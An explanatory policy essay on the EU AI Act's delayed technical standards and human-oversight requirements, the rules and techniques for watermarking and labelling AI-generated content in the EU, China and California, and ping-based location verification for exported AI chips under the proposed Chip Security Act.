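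Suppose a bank must accept or reject 1,000 loan applications and can choose between two systems. A scorecard that adds up points for income, debts and so on gets 120 decisions wrong, while a neural network gets 60 wrong. A loan officer reviewing the scorecard's decisions can see why an applicant failed and notice when the reason is silly, but an officer reviewing the network's decisions has no idea which 60 are wrong. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

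| System and reviewer | Wrong before review | What the reviewer does | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard, with a reviewer who understands it | 120 | Corrects 60 errors and makes 10 new ones | 70 |
| Neural network, with a reviewer who always agrees | 60 | Nothing | 60 |
| Neural network, with a reviewer who overrides 100 decisions at random | 60 | Corrects 6 errors and makes 94 new ones | 148 |

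The bank gets the fewest errors if it uses the network and the loan officer never intervenes, but that is hardly the effective oversight Article 14 requires. If the bank wants a reviewer who can correct the system, it has to choose the scorecard and accept ten more wrong decisions per thousand.

The conflict is sometimes less sharp. For many tasks a simple model does about as well as a complicated one. A loan officer who doesn't understand the network can also catch its errors by checking facts that weren't in its input, for instance by phoning an employer. Software that explains a network's decisions might help too, but a misleading explanation could leave a reviewer worse off than no explanation. Pouget cites a 2020 study in which researchers manipulated two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, to make untrustworthy models look reliable.

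A standard could require companies to test oversight by planting known errors among a few hundred decisions and counting how many the reviewers catch. The test would be inexpensive and repeatable, and an outsider could verify the result. But someone must decide what share of the errors reviewers have to catch, such as 30% or 80%, and how many correct decisions they may wrongly overturn. More engineering will not settle this, just as it will not settle the choice between competing measures of fairness. Lawmakers left the decision to a technical committee, which may be one reason its members find it hard to agree.

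A standard that covers only procedure would be easier to write. It could require training for reviewers, a stop button and a log of every override. The bank could meet all of these requirements even with the loan officer who always agrees. This would be the kind of weak standard Pouget feared, and the presumption of conformity would make it hard for an authority to object.

### Late drafts and a shortcut

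JTC 21 began work on the Commission's request while the law was still changing, and the Commission had to revise the request to fit the final text. After the committee missed the deadlines of April and August 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met in mid-October and agreed on what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a plan for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would give final comments on each draft, and if the public enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

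The shortcut saves time but sacrifices some quality. When CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, they will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. They might therefore publish a standard with a real fault that a company or campaign group has already pointed out. If the Commission then cites that version, companies can build to it and benefit from the presumption of conformity until a corrected version replaces it.

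The shortcut also leaves more of the drafting to a few people. Pouget had already reported that human rights organisations were nervous about giving such decisions to industry-led bodies with more experience of physical safety than of equality or justice. In 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability when it adopts AI standards. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026).

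The first finished standard was EN 18286, on quality management. It appears to have gone through the ordinary procedure, because CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

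EN 18286 sets out how a company should organise its work, including who is responsible for what, how to control a system from design to retirement, and which documents to keep. It mainly supports Article 17, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The standard is useful, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* seems to overstate its effect in saying that it "changes everything." A company could follow EN 18286 faithfully and still not know how accurate its hiring software must be or what would count as effective oversight.

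In early December 2026 the rest of the series was unfinished, and CEN and CENELEC had less than four weeks to meet their own target. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. If the remaining standards were ready by the end of December and the Commission reviewed them at the same pace, it would cite them around the start of April 2027. Companies would then have eight months to apply them before the duties on stand-alone systems begin on 2 December 2027. If the drafts slipped by another eight months, the duties would again begin before the standards were in place.

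### A conditional date or a fixed one

By autumn 2025 it was clear that the standards would not be ready by the original application dates, when companies would have to start complying. The European Commission was also behind with its own guidance, and still listed twelve kinds as in preparation. On 19 November it issued its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would delay those dates. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed that a delay was needed but changed how it would work.

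| | Original date | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that support is available, or 2 December 2027 if that is earlier | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the Commission confirms that support is available, or 2 August 2028 if that is earlier | 2 August 2028 |

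The Commission wanted to avoid making companies comply before they had the tools to do so. It argued that the added costs of keeping the original date without standards, guidance or national authorities in place would outweigh the benefits. Under its plan, companies would normally have had at least six months to use the tools before the duties began. The two backstop dates limited how long the duties could be delayed.

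Several governments cared more about having a date they could plan for. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), collected that February, Ireland called fixed and predictable extensions essential for legal certainty, and Denmark also supported definitive deadlines. Finland wanted companies and public bodies to have plenty of notice. The preamble to the final law also gives legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays as reasons for fixed dates.

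The governments had the better argument on certainty, mainly because the Commission's trigger was so vague. The Commission would have had to confirm that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, which could mean harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. A company could not have predicted whether the Commission would wait for all the standards or consider a set of guidelines enough. If it waited for the decision, it would then have had six months to redesign a product. The plan also did not guarantee that compliance tools would exist when the duties began, because the duties would have applied on the backstop dates even without them.

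The fixed dates probably also create better incentives. Many of the experts on JTC 21 work for companies that the duties will bind. Under the Commission's plan, the duties would have applied sooner if the standards were finished early, so these companies could have gained months by working slowly. With fixed dates, working slowly doesn't postpone the duties, and it leaves the companies less time to prepare. A law should not reward deliberate delay, although there is no sign that anyone has delayed the standards on purpose.

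The governments fixed the same dates that the Commission had proposed as backstops, so they gave up the chance that its conditional plan would make the duties start earlier. An earlier start would have required the Commission to confirm that support was available, and to do so before 2 June 2027 for stand-alone systems or before 2 August 2027 for products. If it had confirmed this in early April 2027, when it might cite the remaining standards, the duties would have begun about two months earlier for stand-alone systems and about four months earlier for products. That seems a small delay to accept in exchange for a date that companies can budget for.

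A fixed date is useful only if people expect it to hold. The original Act also set fixed dates, but the EU abandoned them. Parliament and the Council signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties on stand-alone systems would have applied. Companies may now reasonably plan on another postponement, as American carmakers did after their first one. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place in due time, but they set no penalty for failure and no date for the standards.

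The Commission had not compared the options itself. It produced no impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were technical and there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. A conditional date and a fixed one were surely two such options. The Commission did estimate that the whole package, including the delay, would save about €297 million to €433 million.

### Objections to the delay

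Critics can fairly say that the EU rewarded lateness, and some of the late parties helped approve the delay. The governments that sit in the Council were responsible for setting up the national authorities, which were late too. Ireland asked for more consideration of a German suggestion to extend the governments' deadline for choosing supervisors, or to pause legal action against those that missed it.

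The EU could have applied some of the high-risk duties before every tool was ready. American carmakers had to meet interim limits while the final ones were suspended, but the EU set no interim requirements for high-risk systems. The regulation postpones nearly all the duties together, including those on documentation and quality management, which even Pouget's argument gives little reason to delay. EN 18286 was ready in the month the regulation was signed, so lawmakers could have applied Article 17 within a year or so and the duties on oversight and accuracy later. They delayed the duty to mark AI-generated content by only four months, and only for systems already on the market.

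The delay also leaves people with less protection, and for some systems the effect will be permanent. The Act exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market on the application date, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling identical ones. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting the requirements. The EU postponed the date for stand-alone systems by 16 months, which gave companies that much longer to bring products under the exemption. The exemption also gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even those that would make the system safer.

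Spain objected that the exemption left such systems "devoid of effective regulatory oversight", and proposed that all of them comply by 2 August 2030. The final law sets that deadline only for systems meant for public authorities. The exemption may matter less than it seems, because companies update AI software often and a significant change to a system ends its exemption. The effect will depend on which changes authorities treat as significant.

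People have some legal protection in the meantime, because the Act's bans already apply, as do older laws on data protection and discrimination. A rejected job applicant can still sue, but discrimination by software is hard to prove without the evidence that the high-risk duties would create, such as logs, test results and a description of the training data.

Denmark supported the fixed dates but complained that the EU was postponing the guidance along with the duties. It wanted the guidance published at least six months before the duties began. The final law gives more notice than that for AI in products. The Commission must explain by 1 August 2027 how the AI Act fits with existing product rules, a year before the duties for those products apply. Makers of stand-alone systems have less time. They must have a plan for monitoring their systems after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September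 2027 to publish guidance and a template for it, three months before their duties begin.

The most serious objection is that more time may not help, because the hardest requirements have not changed. The Commission presented this as reassurance when it wrote that its proposal did not affect the "substantive requirements" or the range of systems covered. The final law narrows that range somewhat, for example by tightening the definition of a safety component and moving AI in machinery to a separate law. But the wording of Articles 14 and 15 has not changed since 2024, and a bank choosing between the scorecard and the neural network faces the same problem in 2027 as it would have in 2026.

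The extra 16 months could be enough if the standards are late because committees are slow. But if they are late because nobody knows how to test a neural network for unexpected failures, the committee will have to wait for a scientific advance or settle for tests it knows are weak. The Commission could write common specifications instead, but its staff would have the same science to work with and would also have to decide how many errors a loan officer must catch.

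## Marking AI-generated content

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by a year or more but kept its marking rule almost on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) has required companies that supply generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the images, audio, video and text the systems produce. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. These dates were realistic because much of the engineering existed. Companies could already attach signed records to files and hide signals in pictures. Because neither method worked perfectly, lawmakers limited the duty to what is technically feasible, so someone has to decide what is feasible.

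### Who decides what is feasible

Article 50(2) requires companies to mark their output and make it detectable. The European Commission (2026) treats the two requirements as inseparable in guidelines it published two weeks before the duty began, so a company that marks every picture but gives nobody a way to find the marks is breaking the law.

The company's methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". According to the guidelines, a method is reliable if it can tell the company's AI output from other content in normal conditions, and robust if it can still do so after ordinary edits and deliberate attacks. It is effective if people can use it to recognise AI content. Interoperability means that detection works across companies, which matters because someone checking a suspicious photograph rarely knows which image generator made it.

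The feasibility clause requires companies to take account of the type of content, the cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The European Commission interprets "state of the art" as accepted good practice, which excludes methods that are still experimental. A company need not use a technique that nobody has developed or put on the market. But feasibility is an objective test, so a company's own small budget or lack of engineers doesn't excuse it. Companies also have to improve their marks as the state of the art improves.

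Before 1970, a similar feasibility condition gave American carmakers a reason not to perfect exhaust controls. AI companies would find it harder to stall Article 50(2) in this way, at least while they compete. Once one company sells a watermark that survives cropping, its rivals can no longer claim that such a watermark is infeasible. They could all still make that claim if they all held back from developing one.

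Each company first judges what is feasible by choosing its techniques and testing them. A regulator can then disagree. The European Union confirmed in the July amendment that the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most of the rest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a company contests a decision, the courts will have to interpret the feasibility clause.

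Most of the practical guidance on what "feasible" means comes from a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Independent experts drafted it with the help of AI companies, campaign groups and academics, and the Commission published it on 10 June. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, declared it adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Signing does not prove compliance, but a company that signs can expect regulators to check mainly whether it has followed the Code. A company that does not sign has to justify its own methods, and the Commission suggests that it compare them with the Code's, measure by measure.

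### Metadata, watermarks and records

The simplest mark is metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside the content. An image generator can add a note that the picture is AI-generated, with the time and a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it to see who signed the note and whether anyone has changed it since. The check gives a clear answer, and common standards for signed metadata already exist.

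Metadata fails when it is separated from the content it describes. A screenshot copies the picture without the metadata, and many websites remove the metadata when they compress an upload. Text copied out of a chat window has no file to hold metadata. Signing metadata also depends on keeping the key secret, which is difficult if the AI system runs on the user's own computer.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. The AI system makes slight changes to pixels, sounds or word choices that people don't notice but a detector can find. A good image watermark can survive a screenshot. But a detector gives only a probability that the watermark is present, and heavy editing lowers it. Each company also tends to use its own watermark, which only that company's detector can read.

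If anyone can use a watermark detector, people trying to remove the mark can use it to check whether they have succeeded. Restricting the detector to the company avoids this, but the public then has to trust the company's results. The European Commission's Code recommends ordinary security measures, such as limits on the number of queries, and directs companies to test whether their marks can be removed or copied.

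Copying a watermark can do as much harm as removing one. If somebody copies an AI watermark onto a genuine video of a politician taking a bribe, the politician can point to the detector and call the video fake. People who rely on marks need to know how easily others can forge them. A company that tests only how well its marks resist removal would not find this out.

Companies can also keep records of what their systems produce, without altering the content. With fingerprinting, a company reduces each picture or sound to a short description, stores that description, and later searches for a match. With logging, it stores the text word for word. Because the record is stored separately, nobody can remove it by editing the content. However, the company has to store and search an enormous number of outputs, many of them private, and a search for a text's exact words will fail if someone has rewritten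 the text. Under the Code, both methods are optional and neither is sufficient on its own. Companies that log must let users control how long the data is kept, so users may be able to delete the record.

All these methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the AI system. For instance, the software that picks each word from the model's suggestions usually adds the text watermark. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with different software that leaves the watermark out. Forensic detection would avoid this problem because it looks for traces that AI leaves unintentionally, such as unnatural textures in a photograph, but it is the least mature method. The Code treats it as not yet able to meet the law's requirements and leaves it optional.

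| Method | Where the evidence is | Main weakness | Status in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | In the file, beside the content | Lost in screenshots and many uploads | Required where the format allows it |
| Watermark | In the pixels, sounds or words | Gives only a probability, which editing lowers | Required, except for very short text |
| Fingerprint or log | In the company's database | Privacy, cost and scale | Optional |
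| Forensic detection | In unintended traces of AI | Too many mistakes | Optional |

### How a text watermark works

Text is the hardest content to mark. A system can slightly alter many of the millions of pixels in a photograph without anyone noticing, but a paragraph has perhaps a hundred words, and every change of wording is visible.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one. To add a watermark, the software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to give each candidate a random-looking score, as the AI researcher Raschka explains, and then favours candidates with good scores. Researchers published a method of this kind in 2023, and Google DeepMind has marked Gemini's text with its own version, SynthID, since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks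 Work*.

In the green-list method, a key randomly divides the vocabulary into equal green and red halves at each step, and the software favours green words. Suppose the model has written "The evening was" and gives "cold" and "chilly" similar probabilities. If "chilly" is green and "cold" is red, the software will probably choose "chilly". After different words, "chilly" might be red, so a reader can't spot the pattern by looking for words that appear unusually often. Somebody with the key can recreate every division and count the green words.

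About half the words in an unmarked text will be green by chance. If a text has *n* words, of which *G* are green, the usual test compares *G* with the expected number:

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies by chance. In a 200-word text with 130 green words, z = (130 − 100)/√50, or about 4.2. Only about one unmarked text in 75,000 of that length would have at least 130 green words, so the count is strong evidence of a watermark. In a 25-word text with 16 green words, z is only 1.4, and about one unmarked text in nine would have at least that many. The proportion of green words is almost the same in both texts (65% and 64%), but the shorter one has too few words to rule out chance.

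| Text | Words | Green words | z | Unmarked texts that score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked passage | 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| The same passage after an editor replaces half the words | 200 | 115 | 2.1 | 1 in 50 |
| Short marked reply | 25 | 16 | 1.4 | 1 in 9 |
| Marked passage inside an unmarked article | 2,000 | 1,030 | 1.3 | 1 in 11 |

The edited passage keeps about 65 green words among the 100 that survive and gains about 50 among the 100 new ones. In practice it would probably score lower still, because a word's colour depends on the words before it, and an editor who changes one word can change the colour of the next few. A detector could find the passage hidden in the long article by testing one stretch at a time, but each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. (The figures also treat every word as a separate coin toss, which is not quite right for a text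 that repeats its phrases.)

False alarms matter because detectors check so many unmarked texts. If a university tested a million unmarked essays and accused every student whose essay scored 4.2 or more, it would accuse about 13 innocent students. Lowering the threshold to 1.4 to catch short texts would raise that number to around 100,000.

A company can make short texts detectable by favouring green words more strongly. If 80% of the words were green, a text of about 45 words would be enough for a score of 4. But the software would have to reject the model's most likely word more often, which would make the writing worse. Some texts leave little choice of words, however long they are. After "The capital of France is", the only good next word is "Paris", whether or not it is green. Android Authority reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges that watermarks are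 weaker in factual passages for this reason.

The Code exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Kalina Bontcheva, a co-chair of the drafting group, said the drafters had discussed this threshold with major AI companies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Based on the arithmetic, the threshold seems reasonable, but it exempts a lot of text in practice. Most product reviews, social media posts and text messages are shorter, so someone can flood a website with fake reviews using unmarked text from a company that fully complies with the Code.

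### Does a watermark spoil the writing?

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide. It first said on its support page that this would not change the meaning, quality or readability of an answer. The technology blogger John Gruber objected in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) that a hidden signal in the choice of words must sometimes change the words, and that a writing tool should not give up any quality to show where a text came from. Anthropic later made the more careful claim that watermarking had no "practical" impact on quality.

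The watermark changes some words, as Gruber says, but its average effect on quality seems to be very small. Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2024 that it had compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini answers, some with a watermark and some without, and found no meaningful difference. Bontcheva says that quality suffers only in very short texts. Ratings of chatbot answers don't show whether the changes would matter to a novelist or anyone else who cares about exact wording.

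A more practical worry is that people may misread a watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who writes a release and asks Claude to tidy it up could end up with an AI signature on it. The law does not require a mark in this case, since the Commission's guidelines exempt grammar correction, light polishing and translation. But software that adds a watermark as the model writes can't easily distinguish exempt tasks from those that need a mark, so it may well mark both. Anthropic says that its detector can estimate only the likelihood that Claude wrote part of a text, but an employer or teacher may take a positive result to mean that Claude wrote all of it.

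### Two layers, and no pass mark

The Code's drafters concluded that no single technique meets all four of the law's requirements for most content. Signatories must therefore generally mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs with at least two layers, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Each layer compensates for weaknesses in the other. Anyone can check who signed a photograph if its metadata is intact, and the watermark may remain even if a website has removed the metadata.

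Text outside a file needs only a watermark, since it has nowhere to carry metadata. This leaves such text, which has the weakest watermarks, without a second layer. A closed product such as a car's navigation system can also use a single layer if its output cannot leave the product. A company may replace the two layers with one technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well.

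The drafters relaxed several requirements over six months. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, notes that the first would have required fingerprinting or logging where necessary, and the second a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video. All of these methods are optional in the final version. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, observes that requirements for companies that supply only the underlying models became recommendations, which fits the Act better because Article 50 applies to systems.

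The interoperability requirement, by contrast, became stricter. No common standard existed for detecting different companies' watermarks, so the drafters gave signatories until 2 February 2027 to provide one of several solutions. Signatories can let other programs query their detector through a common interface, embed a public "signpost" that shows which detector to use, or build a shared detector with other companies. Any other solution has to work comparably well. The drafters applied the duty to mark straight away and set a later date for the part that still needed engineering, which is a sensible way to treat a control that is nearly ready.

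The Code sets no passing score. It calls for low error rates without setting a maximum, and it lists edits that a mark should survive, such as compression and cropping, without specifying how often. American carmakers faced a fixed limit and a prescribed test, but an AI company may use its own internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and a regulator may review the results. Companies that choose their own tests have an incentive to pick ones they will pass. A common test for image watermarks would be easy to run, but someone would have to choose the required score.

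The Code also makes text watermarks hard for outsiders to verify. Detectors must normally be free and open to the public, but companies may restrict a text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because its results might mislead other people. These restrictions must be temporary, but they end only when better detectors arrive, and the Code sets no date. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 20 November 2026) reported that Claude was already marking much of its text and that most people had no way to test for it.

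### Signatures and measured results

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for suppliers, according to the European Commission's list. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, whose products must account for a large share of the world's AI-generated content. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney and Elon Musk's AI company were not on the list. The total is a poor measure of coverage because Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona each count as one signatory, just as Google does.

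There is little evidence yet of how well signatories keep their commitments. They must show their test results to regulators on request but need not publish them. The grace period for older systems ended only on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky (2026) noted that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. It was at least short and final, unlike the exemption for older high-risk systems.

*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) provides a baseline from before the duty began. It examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them and adequate labelling of deepfakes in 18%. Several large companies already marked their images, so a lack of technology was evidently not the obstacle for the systems that didn't. In such a case, a legal duty may help a great deal even if it requires no new technology.

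Marks are of little use if websites ignore or delete them. In 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30%. That October, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with signed metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The EU's Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. Slaughter and May finds it unclear who would be liable if someone removed the marks from a deepfake and spread it online, since the company that made the system might have done everything the law required.

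### Platform duties in China and California

China's labelling rules covered platforms from the start. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued a rule on labelling AI-generated content, along with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies therefore had about six months to implement the technical instructions, while signatories to the EU's Code had less than eight weeks.

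The Chinese standard is also far more specific. AI services must add visible labels to content that could mislead people. The height of a label on a picture must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side, which an inspector can check by measuring. Services must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service. The rule encourages watermarks but does not require them. The Chinese authorities avoided most arguments about feasibility by requiring only methods that were ready, but metadata is the easiest kind of hidden mark to lose.

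Platforms are supposed to make up for some of that loss. They have to check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. If the label is missing but the user says that AI made the content, the platform labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If the user declares nothing either but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected. This last category relies on forensic detection, which the EU's experts considered too immature to require. The cautious wording limits the damage from a mistake, but labeling a genuine picture as suspected could still harm the photographer.

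California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies in stages. Its rules for developers were due to start in January 2026, but an amendment signed in October 2025 delayed them to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Developers of services with more than a million monthly users must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those services generate. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove "to the extent it is technically feasible", a qualification similar to the one in Article 50. The Act does not cover text, for which watermarks are least reliable.

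| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start for AI services | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Text | Covered, but the Code exempts fewer than 200 tokens | Covered | Not covered |
| Hidden mark | Generally metadata and a watermark | Metadata, with watermarks encouraged | A disclosure that is hard to remove |
| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must check for marks and label posts | Must find and display marks from 2027 |

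The same amendment gave large online platforms until 1 January 2027 to detect standard provenance data (signed information about where a file came from), show it to users, and stop knowingly removing it where feasible. From the same date, websites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer ones that fail to add the required disclosures. This rule covers some open-weight systems that a duty on large services would miss, although users can still alter a system after downloading it.

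From 2028, new cameras, phones and other recording devices must let users attach signed information to genuine photographs and recordings. The order of the deadlines makes sense because developers have to mark content before platforms have anything to display, and device makers need the most time because they design hardware years ahead. The device rule also helps people prove that content is genuine. A person who makes a deepfake with altered software will never mark it, but a news photographer has good reason to show that a picture is real.

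## Location checks on exported AI chips

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, already builds secret keys into its processors, and some members of the US Congress want to use those keys to find out where exported chips end up.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. American companies can still sell them to approved buyers in countries such as Malaysia, on the assumption that the chips will stay there, but the rules provide no way to check. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, can't reliably know where chips go after the first export.

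Smugglers have many opportunities because most of the chips are made outside the US, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained this to Tavenner in October 2026, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. In a typical scheme, a shell company in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace other routes, including purchases by universities.

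By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which gives a minimum, but the estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling went undetected.

BIS uses trade records, intelligence, industry tips and visits to foreign buyers to look for diverted chips. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, a practice that Reuters revealed in August 2025 and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) discusses. These devices can track a crate to a warehouse, but they are little use once someone unpacks the servers.

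### How a chip's reply limits its distance

To check where exported chips are, researchers have concentrated on delay-based location verification, which CSET calls ping-based. It measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and records how long the reply took. A smuggler can't reuse an old reply because the number is new each time, and one chip can't answer for another because every chip has its own key.

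The time then gives a maximum distance. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go to the chip and back. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres must satisfy:

d ≤ 300 × t / 2

A chip's reply can't travel faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. The operator can make the chip look further away than it is by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer.

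Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, where there is a trusted server. Shenzhen, where vendors have openly sold restricted chips, is about 2,500 km away. A chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to the server.

| Fastest reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur | Greatest possible distance | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 milliseconds | 30 km | The chip is in or near the city |
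| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | It is in Malaysia or close by |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | It is not in mainland China |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | It could be in southern China |

Real replies are slower than the formula assumes, so the distance limit it gives is looser. Light travels through optical fibre at only about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and routers and the chip itself need time to process the message. If a chip were 300 km from the server but connected by 450 km of cable, the signal would spend 4.5 milliseconds in the cable on the round trip. With another 3.5 milliseconds of processing, the total would be 8 milliseconds, which would show only that the chip was within 1,200 km, four times the real distance. The server can reduce the problem by sending many challenges and using only the fastest reply. It can't safely assume fibre speeds, because a smuggler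 might use a radio link, which carries signals at almost the full speed of light.

Adding servers narrows the area where the chip could be. If two servers 2,000 km apart each get a reply from the chip in 12 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,800 km of both. It therefore lies where two circles of that radius overlap, an area one-third the size of either circle. A third server close to the chip would narrow the area much further.

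Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres, but export rules mostly depend on which country a chip is in. Checking the country is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could rule out that a chip is in China only if the chip replied in under a millisecond.

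### Cost, prototypes and evasion

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Brass and Aarne found that a software-only version of the method looked feasible and relatively cheap. Transformer reports the institute's estimates as less than $1 million to roll out the necessary firmware (the built-in software that runs a chip) and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 trusted servers. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. AI Frontiers describes a case in which smugglers sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price, even 500 servers would cost about as much each year as 330 chips. The estimates leave out the cost of investigators to follow up suspicious results.

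Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips using servers from Google's ordinary cloud service, which suggests that a regulator might not need to build its own entire network. The demonstration shows that a chip can respond correctly when its owner cooperates, and the readiness scale would rate that use as currently deployable. Nobody has shown that the method works worldwide against owners who try to defeat it, so near-term seems a fairer rating for that use.

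A well-resourced smuggler could try to extract a chip's secret key and give it to a computer in the approved country. That computer would answer the challenges while the chip ran in China. Extracting a key should be difficult, but a technique that worked on thousands of chips would be very valuable to smugglers.

A simpler way to evade the check is to disconnect the chip from the internet. The server then gets no reply, which is suspicious, but honest owners also switch machines off, and some keep them offline for security, so BIS would have to send someone to look. Location checks also won't find most chips that have already been smuggled, because their new owners have no reason to install the firmware.

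A chip can stay where it should be while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* uses the example of a processor in Singapore, which might serve an American cloud company's local customers or an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. The article goes too far in concluding that tracking isn't feasible at scale, but a regulator would need other rules and evidence to deal with rented chips.

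CSET compared ping-based location checks with four alternatives: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections and inventory software. It also considered locating chips electronically by satellite or through the networks they connect to. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four requirements. CSET then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. He expects location checks to expose some smuggling rings and raise the costs of others, but says that stopping all smuggling would be impossible.

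### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties sponsored a matching bill. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification for exported advanced chips. The government would then study what further security mechanisms the chips needed, so the first deadline would not depend on more ambitious hardware such as on-chip meters or remote off-switches. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

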